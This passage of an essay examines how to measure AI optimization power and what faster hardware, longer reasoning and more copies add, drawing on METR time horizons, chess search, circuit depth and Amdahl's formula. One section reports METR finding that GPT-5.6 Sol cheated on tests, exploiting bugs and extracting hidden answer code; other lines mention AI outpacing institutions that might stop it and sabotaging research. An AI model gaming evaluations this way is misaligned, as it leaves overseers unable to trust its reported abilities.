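Cross and colleagues use this definition to study agents whose values are slightly wrong. In one example, an agent controls two railroad switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with its owners about the other three settings, which it values at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but mistakenly gives the crash a value of 1. If all the settings start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimizer of strength 1 causes a crash 31% of the time, and one of strength 10 does so 70% of the time. Their theorems describe what happens as the strength, k, grows without limit, so the theorems don't require knowing k for a real agent.

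An observer could estimate k from an agent's behavior. If an agent chooses between pairs of options that start out equally likely, and nine times in ten picks the one worth 2 more units of utility, its k is about 1.1. But if we multiply all the utilities by ten, the same behavior gives a k of 0.11, so we can't use k to compare agents with different goals. k also means different things for different kinds of optimizer, because the definition also covers one that jumps straight to the best state at any strength above zero.

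### What evaluators use instead

People who test AI systems rarely measure optimization power in bits. They use a rule to rank outcomes and compare the system with something they can observe, usually other players or human workers.

Game ratings are the oldest example. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and each further 400 points multiplies these odds by ten. A rating gap is therefore a logarithm of the odds, like a number of bits, with about 120 points for each doubling. The rules of chess settle which results count as better, and the players serve as one another's baseline. But the ratings mean nothing outside that group of players, so they can't be used to explain what it would mean for AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, to be better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. *A universal score for optimizers* set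 out to make sense of that claim.

Other evaluators combine many tests. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index, which uses one set of results to estimate both how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that most test scores have no natural unit. A typical score is the fraction of a mix of tasks that a model completes, so progress looks fast or slow depending on which tasks the designers chose. An index reduces the influence of any single test, but its units are still set by convention.

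METR, a research organization, uses human working time as its unit. It times skilled people doing a range of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

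A time horizon in hours is easier to understand than a number of bits, but the same proportional increase in the horizon can reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

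METR also needs tasks that a model fails in order to measure that model, and it is running out of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

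Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He adds that the human times come from a small and biased sample. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in those companies' real research than the horizons suggest. He also finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. These findings are good evidence that a horizon is not the length of job a machine can be given. They are weaker evidence that the horizons are wrong about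 the tasks they cover, because work inside a company is messier and harder to score.

METR has also tried a measure that addresses the complaint about stakes. Its expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), is the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each got up to $10,000 per run. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300.

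This measure scores larger improvements higher, accounts for the resources used, and uses the existing record as its baseline, so nobody has to imagine a random world. It works because the contest has a single agreed measure of success, which few goals outside engineering have.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

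| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating isn't a neutral compromise, because it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The rule for counting cheating also changes the model's rank. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

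The three figures reflect a disagreement about how to rank outcomes. Suppose a random program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a task as intended, the same chance of passing by a trick, and otherwise fails. A program that finds the trick scores 9 bits if the trick ranks equal to a solution, and 0 bits if it ranks equal to a failure.

Yudkowsky's definition uses the agent's own preferences, but nobody knows what Sol's are. If Sol was trying to satisfy the scoring program, stealing the answer was successful steering, like Kasparov kicking the computer off the table. If it was trying to follow the instructions, it failed. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the preferences may differ from one test to the next. A customer who wants honest work would care about the 11.3 hours. Someone worried about what the model could achieve against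 its owner's wishes can't dismiss the higher figures so easily, although those figures may reflect flaws in METR's tests as much as the model's ability.

### Comparisons that hold under any baseline

Most of these objections affect the number but don't reverse the order of two results. If two systems attempt the same task and everyone agrees how to rank the outcomes, the system with the better outcome can't score lower, whatever the baseline, because every outcome at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one.

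The order can hold even when results are uncertain. Suppose system A writes a working program in 90% of its attempts and a working program that is also fast in 50%, while system B does so in 70% and 30%. A is more likely to reach each level of success, so it scores higher in bits under any baseline that gives every level some chance. It also has the higher average utility, however much better each level is than the one below. Neither the safe plan nor the gamble is more likely to reach every level. The safe plan is more likely to reach at least 3, but only the gamble can reach 4, so their ranking depends on how much better a 4 is.

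Differences between two results on the same task are also more stable than the scores. Suppose an agent gets Armstrong's printer to print 999 with an old computer and 0 with a new one. Its score rises from 23 bits to 33 on the ten-digit printer, and from 56 to 66 on the twenty-digit printer. The gain is 10 bits in both cases because the size of the outcome space cancels out. The gain still depends on the baseline, but only on the ratio between the baseline probability of a result at least as good as the old one and that of a result at least as good as the new one.

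The measure works much less well for comparing different tasks. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* contrasts subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If both problems are sized so that a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of solving either, each solution counts as about 20 bits, even though a pocket calculator can subtract and nobody knows a fast method that works for all such formulas.

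Even on a single task, a score needs a time limit. In the same discussion, Tyler complained that an exhaustive search gets different scores after ten minutes and ten years. Armstrong replied that a system's circumstances set the limit. If somebody will smash an AI system unless it produces something within a year, and its exhaustive search would take ten years, the system scores nothing.

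## What faster processing adds

A processor ten times as fast would save the AI system in Armstrong's example, because its ten-year search would then finish just in time. Speed adds to optimization power only when there is a deadline like this, a rival, or some other reason time matters. How much it adds depends on whether the system uses the extra time to make more separate attempts or to take more steps that build on one another.

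### More attempts before the deadline

After N tries, the random antenna search typically had a design in about the top 1/N, which is log₂ N bits of optimization. Suppose a fraction p of all possible designs meet some quality threshold. One try misses the threshold with probability 1 − p, so all N tries miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/N this is about 37%, so the search will probably find a design in the top 1/N. For p = 1/(10N) it is about 90%, so the search will rarely do much better.

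If a blind search makes N tries before the deadline, a processor 1,000 times as fast makes 1,000 × N. Because log₂(1,000 × N) is about 10 more than log₂ N, the speed-up adds about 10 bits to the search, whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

How much those 10 bits improve the best design depends partly on how many designs have already been searched. If the quality of the designs follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million about 4.9, so the second factor of 1,000 adds only about half as much quality as the first.

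None of this requires a faster processor, because the tries don't depend on one another. A thousand slow processors would find equally good designs by the same deadline. A language model that attempts a problem many times gains in the same way.

### Steps that wait for one another

Extra processors are a poor substitute for speed when each step needs the result of the last. Suppose every room in a treasure hunt has two doors and a clue that shows which one to take. The treasure is 40 doors away, and we rank hunters by how many doors in a row they get right. Random choices would get the first 20 right about once in a million tries, so a hunter who follows one clue a minute for 20 minutes achieves 20 bits. A hunter who is twice as fast achieves 40 bits, whereas doubling the speed of a blind search would add only one bit.

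A team could beat the single hunter only by guessing ahead, with someone waiting in every room that might come next. Reading ten clues at once this way would take 1,023 people, and reading twenty would take more than a million.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many problems people want AI to solve are like the treasure hunt. In its Sudoku example, many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones, because the blanks in the hard puzzle depend on each other.

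The formal definition of a parallel problem uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each has to wait for the one before. A problem counts as parallel if circuits of manageable size can solve it with a depth that grows very slowly, like a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Otherwise it is inherently serial. The standard example of a serial problem is working out what a given circuit will output, where the obvious method is to go through the gates in order. Another is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells where eight simple rules determine each new row from the one above. Nobody knows a general way to find the color of a cell in the millionth row without working through the rows before it.

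Nobody has proved that such a shortcut is impossible. But a fast parallel method for either problem would give one for every problem that ordinary computers can solve in reasonable time, and most computer scientists consider that very unlikely.

Liu and colleagues extend the claim to colliding particles, decisions made in sequence and mathematical questions. The claim needs more care here because, as they acknowledge, a problem can be serial in general even when most of the cases people meet can be solved in parallel, and an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough. They also compare grade-school mathematics problems to circuits of arithmetic operations, but these problems have only a handful of steps, and the theory concerns ever larger problems, so it has little bearing on them.

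One fast processor can also do the work of ten slow ones by switching between their tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed.

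### Why language models write out their reasoning

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process their whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. If a model has to answer immediately, the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Writing out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, lets the model read back each token and build on it, so the limit rises with the length of the text.

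Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a very restricted class of parallel problems if it answers at once. With T steps of reasoning, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. But they also showed that a chain of reasoning adds nothing if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which gives about 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly found that a logarithmic chain adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems.

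These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, which training may never find. Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on four tasks. One was addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, which is easy to do in parallel, and its simplest version needed only one layer. The other three were following a series of shuffles, repeatedly squaring a number, and working out a circuit's output. On these three, models with a chain of thought needed only a few layers, while models without one needed a great many or failed.

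The shuffles show that tasks can be serial to different degrees. Processors working in parallel can combine each pair of neighboring shuffles into one, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in 10 rounds. With enough processors, this is much faster than following the shuffles one by one, but a long enough series still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

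Repeating a computation doesn't always add useful steps. Diffusion models make pictures by removing a little noise in each of many successive rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these models can't solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited rounds. They cite experiments in which image quality stopped improving at about 300 rounds and a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. Running such a model on a faster processor would produce the picture sooner without improving it.

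### Neurons and processors

Bostrom put speed first in the list of advantages that AI Impacts reprints. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as fast. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore take little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Brains make up for this with billions of neurons working in parallel.

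A computer could think 10 million times as fast as a person only on tasks where one tick of its processor can do the work of one firing of a neuron. In one tick, a processor core does something like adding a few numbers, whereas a neuron combines signals from about a thousand others each time it fires. If a language model writes 100 tokens a second, its processor ticks 20 million times for each token, while a neuron could fire twice in that time. The model writes only about 30 times as fast as a person talks, because most of the difference in raw speed goes into the arithmetic behind each token.

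The gap in raw speed is also no longer growing much. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that even Intel's new factories had hardly increased the speed of sequential computation since 2004. Progress since then has come mostly from running more computations at once.

### Speed as extra time

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries to time, by which he means room for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody else had discovered electricity and told them about it. If discoveries didn't have to build on one another, Intel could bring out new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers, which it hasn't tried to do.

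By this standard, computers have an enormous amount of time. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 performs a hundred times as many steps in a day. As Yudkowsky notes, a step is much simpler than a remark, so the comparison shows how much sequential work a processor can do, not how much thinking would get done.

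Small differences in speed can also add up. Sotala calculates that a mind 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year, which should be enough to beat a mind with equal skills and resources. Yudkowsky says it also matters whether an AI can act faster than the institutions that might want to stop it. He estimates that governments react in weeks or months, while individuals, who have less power, react in minutes or seconds.

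Still, Yudkowsky concluded that faster hardware probably wouldn't be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and thought an AI system would be more likely to spread to existing computers than to wait for new chips. He did expect very fast thinking at some point, partly because better algorithms can reduce the number of steps a thought requires.

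### Chess with more time to think

Chess is a good way to measure the value of speed because a program can search more or less while its knowledge stays the same. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself. Its rating was 1,658 Elo when it simply played the move its network ranked highest. With 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card, its rating was 3,251. That gap of 1,593 points corresponds to odds of almost 10,000 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated version.

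The gains shrank as search increased. The last tenfold increase added only 137 rating points, enough for an expected score of 69% in a match against the same program with a tenth of the search. These ratings come from the program's own benchmark, so we can't compare them directly with those of human players. The deepest searches also examined sixteen positions at a time, so they weren't purely sequential.

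A much smaller version of the network, trained to imitate the full one, reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches. The full network reached about 3,114 with 10,000. Ten times as many searches didn't make up for the smaller network's weaker judgment, although each of its searches presumably took less computation.

In 2018, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, exponential growth in intelligence will bring only steady progress. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so a straight line means the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether chess shows diminishing returns therefore depends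 on whether we measure progress in rating points or odds. The ratings also reflect both faster hardware and better programs, whereas the 2026 experiment changes only the amount of search.

For people, the effect of extra time is harder to measure, because players choose how long to think and take longer over difficult positions. A simple comparison of quick and slow moves could therefore make thinking look harmful. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) deals with this by comparing each move with an engine's choice and measuring a position's complexity by how many positions the engine has to examine to look 24 moves ahead. It also accounts for the player's remaining time, since each second spent thinking matters more when few are left. A cleaner test would give players more or less time at random.

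Comparing chess players with chess engines shows how much depends on what each step does. Under the rules that *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes, a player gets 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, or just under three minutes a move over the first 40 moves. By Bostrom's figure, a brain can take about 16,500 neural steps in sequence in that time. The best human player was rated 2,872 in January 2020, while the engine Stockfish 8, restricted to looking 21 moves ahead, was rated about 3,150. A processor goes through 16,500 clock ticks in less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so the engine's advantage in rating is tiny compared with its advantage in speed.

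### Longer reasoning in language models

Researchers can also vary how much a language model writes before it answers. They often compare one long chain of thought with a vote among several short ones that use the same number of tokens in total. This shows whether steps in sequence add something that separate attempts don't.

In several experiments, one long chain of reasoning did better than many short ones. Liu and colleagues report results from a model trained to reason at whatever length the user requests. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, longer chains beat voting at the same token budget. On doctoral-level science questions, they report that accuracy kept rising with longer chains until the context window set a limit, while voting leveled off. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a puzzle much like the treasure hunt, in which they had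 to find out whether points in a network are connected. They proved that for some networks it takes exponentially many short chains to match one long chain, and their experiments with a range of language models supported this.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks in which a model has to carry out many simple steps without losing track. In one test, a version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote several answers at every turn, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would have, and a vote among them decided the final answer. Voting helped slightly, but far less than a chain of thought did. Gemma with voting still did worse than a larger model that answered immediately.

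In other experiments, more thinking made answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on school and competition mathematics. Prompting a model to wait and think more could lower its accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, running several lines of reasoning in parallel was around 22% more accurate than this method, and around 47% more accurate than holding the model to an exact length. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers looked for such failures. The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the researchers built five new tasks on which longer reasoning could lower accuracy. These tasks show that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

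Two further studies found that short answers are often the best. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) generates several solutions and picks the shortest, which gave a better trade-off between tokens and accuracy than voting. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) stops once the first few chains are complete and takes a vote among only those, which also beat an ordinary vote. These results don't show that a model would do better if it thought less. A model writes a short chain when it finds the solution immediately and keeps writing when it has trouble, so length may be a result of the trouble as well as a cause.

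Differences in task and training help reconcile these results. Long chains work best when a problem has many dependent steps, or when the model has learned to make use of the extra length. They work worst when a model has to continue after it has finished. An earlier study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), found that harder questions called for a mix of revising one answer and starting afresh. Choosing the right mix for each level of difficulty could beat separate attempts alone with as little as a quarter of the computation. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so thinking may stop helping at a quite different point for the best systems of 2026.

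Overthinking limits what speed can add, but it doesn't make speed harmful, because a faster processor doesn't force a model to think longer. It is hard to know where to stop, but if the owner knows that answers get worse after 10,000 tokens, they can stop the model there and have the answer sooner, or use the remaining time for new attempts.

### Waiting on the world

Many projects include work that faster thinking can't shorten, such as growing cells, building a telescope or waiting for a reply. A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl published in 1967 describes the effect. If a share f of a job can go n times as fast and the rest can't go any faster, then

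speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Sotala applies the formula to extra processors, but it applies equally well to faster thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 are thinking and 30 are experiments. If the researchers think 1,000 times as fast, the 70 days shrink to under two hours, but the experiments still take 30 days. The project is finished about 3.3 times as fast, and no further increase in thinking speed would shorten it noticeably.

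| Share of the project that can't go faster | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times sooner | 91 times sooner |
| 10% | 5.3 times sooner | 9.9 times sooner |
| 30% | 2.7 times sooner | 3.3 times sooner |
| 70% | 1.4 times sooner | 1.4 times sooner |

The size of that share varies between fields. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on thinking, with astronomy, where researchers who thought twice as fast might still have to wait for telescope time. He suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night. Particle accelerators run around the clock because machine time is scarce. Most laboratories close so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits their progress. This is good evidence about the present, but if thinking became 1,000 times as fast, the instruments in almost any laboratory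 would become the bottleneck.

The formula also assumes that people will do the same project in the same way. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that users with more processors usually take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, researchers who think faster could analyze each experiment more thoroughly and perhaps need fewer of them. And if instruments, rather than slow human brains, limited the speed of research, investors would have a strong reason to pay for faster instruments. Yudkowsky makes this argument but concedes that building new instruments takes much longer than writing new software.

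Whether a "speed explosion" is possible depends largely on the share of the work that can't go faster. In this scenario, AI researchers design a faster chip, run on it, and then design the next one sooner. If the first generation takes 18 months and each generation doubles the researchers' speed, the next ones take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the total time never exceeds 36 months. But if 30% of the first 18 months went into building the chips, and that part can't be sped up, no generation can take less than 5.4 months, so progress levels off at about 3.3 times its original rate.

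Kwa (2026) ran an exercise to imagine what such waiting would look like in METR's own work. Three METR researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours, 17 times that of the best models at the time. Most thought they would get three to five times as much done. These are guesses, and Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated them.

Kwa also sketched a future project on how AI models might sabotage research. The project would take 42 days, with the AI agents working for about 8 hours. The rest would go to human work, training and test runs, and reviews, including 14 days for an AI company to review the findings. Making the agents infinitely fast would shorten the project by less than 1%. If AI systems took over the human work and the reviews, about 12 days of training and testing would remain, making the project 3.5 times as fast.

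Researchers can spend less time waiting by guessing ahead. Kwa expects them to start long experiments before they know whether they will need them. His colleague Tom Cunningham imagines reports in which an agent predicts the reviewers' comments and the results of a survey, so that the author can revise before anyone has replied. Guessing works best when the answers are predictable, which is also when researchers would learn least from waiting for them.

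### A slow company and a fast one

Guesses about faster research usually start from the present and look up. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest looking down first. They imagine three AI companies that use the same total amount of computing:

| | Time to work | Staff | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | none above today's median |
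| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | as in a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people and so do 50 years of work in one. Working day and night accounts for a factor of 3. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress. If so, he argues, we should expect a jump of similar size from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, and his best guess is that AutomatedCorp's algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast. To aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do, human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why human research happens to run at the speed where more speed stops helping.

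Greenblatt himself offers one possible explanation, comparing the situation to a wheat field, where 100 times less water would ruin the harvest but 100 times more wouldn't improve it much. A company that has balanced its spending between staff and computers may be in the same position. He doubts that this matters much, because the computing available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without research stalling for lack of staff. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) replied that experiments close to the size of the largest current models may be the scarce resource, and that their number hasn't grown in the same way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names similar obstacles: limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation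 of models may take months.

If thinking 50 times as fast were the only difference, Amdahl's formula implies that research could go 20 times as fast, as Greenblatt guesses, only if no more than about 3% of the present time goes into waiting. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, who might choose better experiments, so the share spent waiting could be higher than that. But because the thought experiment changes the speed, number and quality of researchers all at once, we can't use it to isolate the effect of speed.

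Forecasters have been more cautious. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. When they were asked to assume that tests had shown AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of them evidently expected progress to be limited by something other than the researchers' ability.

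### Slowing a model down on purpose

Greenblatt says it is hard to be confident about any of this without experiments that vary the researchers' speed. In a short research update from August 2026, listed in its *Notes*, METR checks whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms have been coming faster. Even a clear acceleration in such records wouldn't isolate the effect of speed, because the models have also become more capable and more numerous.

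Nobody can yet make a leading model 1,000 times as fast, but an AI company could estimate how much faster thinking would help by slowing a model down. It could assign projects at random to teams of agents that run at either full speed or a tenth of it, with the same model, tools and number of tokens. Suppose the projects take 10 days at full speed and 73 days at a tenth. Running at a tenth of the speed adds nine times the original thinking time, so the extra 63 days mean that thinking took 7 of the original 10 days and waiting took the other 3. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten the waiting, so it could make such projects at most 3.3 times as fast.

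This would measure how much sooner the same work gets done. To measure how much better the work could be, the company would give all the teams the same deadline and let the fast ones use as many tokens as they had time for. It would have some of the fast teams spend the extra tokens on longer reasoning and others on separate attempts. If both kinds of team did equally well, the gain would come from the number of attempts, and the company could get it by buying more processors. If the teams with longer reasoning did better, the company would have found work for which extra processors can't easily replace speed.

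## What more processors and more copies add

An AI company that buys more chips, but no faster ones, can run either one larger system or more copies of the system it already has. The parts of a larger system constantly exchange information while they work on a single problem, and the extra chips help when that problem can grow along with the system. Copies work alone and pass on only their results. Running more of them helps when their attempts differ and somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

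### A bigger problem in the same time

By Amdahl's formula, if 0.8% of a job has to run step by step, 1,024 processors finish it only about 110 times as fast as one. But Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The three programs calculated stress in a beam, wave motion and unstable fluid flow, and their step-by-step share was between 0.4% and 0.8%.

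The team at Sandia hadn't run the same job on more and more processors. It had given the larger machine a larger job that took about as long, such as a simulation with a finer grid. Loading the program and other serial steps took no longer than before, while the parallel work grew with the number of processors. If s is the share of the running time that goes to serial steps on the parallel machine, and N is the number of processors, then

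speed-up = s + (1 − s) × N

With 1,024 processors and s at 0.4%, this gives about 1,020.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* argues that the two formulas use different serial shares. Gustafson's uses the share of running time on many processors, while Amdahl's uses the share on one. Suppose a program on ten processors spends 60% of its time on serial steps. Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of 4.6, but putting the same 60% into Amdahl's gives only 1.6. A single processor would take 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 times as long, so serial steps would take up only 13% of its time, and with 13% Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. The formulas therefore agree about any particular job, but Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors choose a different job.

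Sotala applies this to minds. Extra parallel power could let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in each decision, much as a larger working memory would, though it might not make the mind faster. A driver with such a mind could consider the weather, the roadworks and the likely movements of other cars together when choosing a route to the airport, but wouldn't decide any sooner.

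But not every problem can usefully grow. A treasure hunt with 40 doors in a row is no easier for a mind that can think about 1,000 doors at once. The serial part may also grow with the problem. In many fluid simulations, halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points but also requires twice as many time steps, so eight times as many processors need twice as long.

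### Bigger brains

A bigger brain is the closest thing in nature to a mind with more processors. Sotala cites studies that link brain size to intelligence in rats, in people and across species. In 2013, Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ in people at about 0.3. At that correlation, brain size would account for 9% of the variation in IQ, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 4.5 IQ points above average. Brain size may cause only part of this difference, because good nutrition and health in childhood could improve both brain size and IQ. Brains 25% larger than average are within the normal range, and people who have them aren't superintelligent.

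The link between brain size and intelligence has large exceptions across species. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom notes that a human brain is only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's.

Our ancestors' brains grew even as they became more efficient, which Yudkowsky compares to the Jevons paradox in economics. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting overall. Similarly, better mental algorithms seem to have made each addition to the brain more valuable, so evolution favored larger brains.

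Fossils are also a poor guide to the value of brain size alone, because the brain's algorithms were changing at the same time. Yudkowsky thinks that if a brain four times as large had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, into a human, evolution would have got there much sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly. The fossil record does count against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponential growth in hardware, because our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

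Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests that there has been no strong recent pressure for larger brains. Perhaps a larger brain would have been hardly any better at thinking, or perhaps better thinking no longer led to more surviving children (John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child).

### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers can give a language model more computation without changing the algorithm. The simplest way is repeated sampling, which means running the same model many times on the same problem. The attempts differ because the model generates its tokens partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, as in the random antenna search. When p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%.

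In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how far this works with models that are now old. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Model | Task | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
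| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Real software issues | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| All Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The DeepSeek model's 56% beat the best single-attempt score at the time, which was 43%. But repeated attempts didn't help the Pythia models with programming contests, presumably because they had practically no chance on any single attempt.

For a set of problems, the gains come more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests, because the easy problems are soon solved and the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this spread of difficulty when Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the resulting curve. If the share of problems whose chance of success on each attempt is below p shrinks in proportion to p^α as p approaches zero, the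 share still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to 1 ÷ k^α. With an α of 0.3, halving the number of unsolved problems takes ten times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

Brown and colleagues also compared running a larger model with making more attempts with a smaller one, using the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. With the same amount of computation, the smaller model can make many more attempts. It solved more problems than the larger model on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always the better choice for programming contests.

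Another option is to let a single attempt run longer. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), a coding model with 8 billion parameters gained little from being allowed more than about 140 turns, because by then it had usually finished or was stuck repeating approaches that didn't work. A fresh attempt might start differently, but fresh attempts may vary less than one would hope. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that training often leaves a model with only a few strategies. If none of them suits the problem, p is tiny and the model may need an impractical number of attempts.

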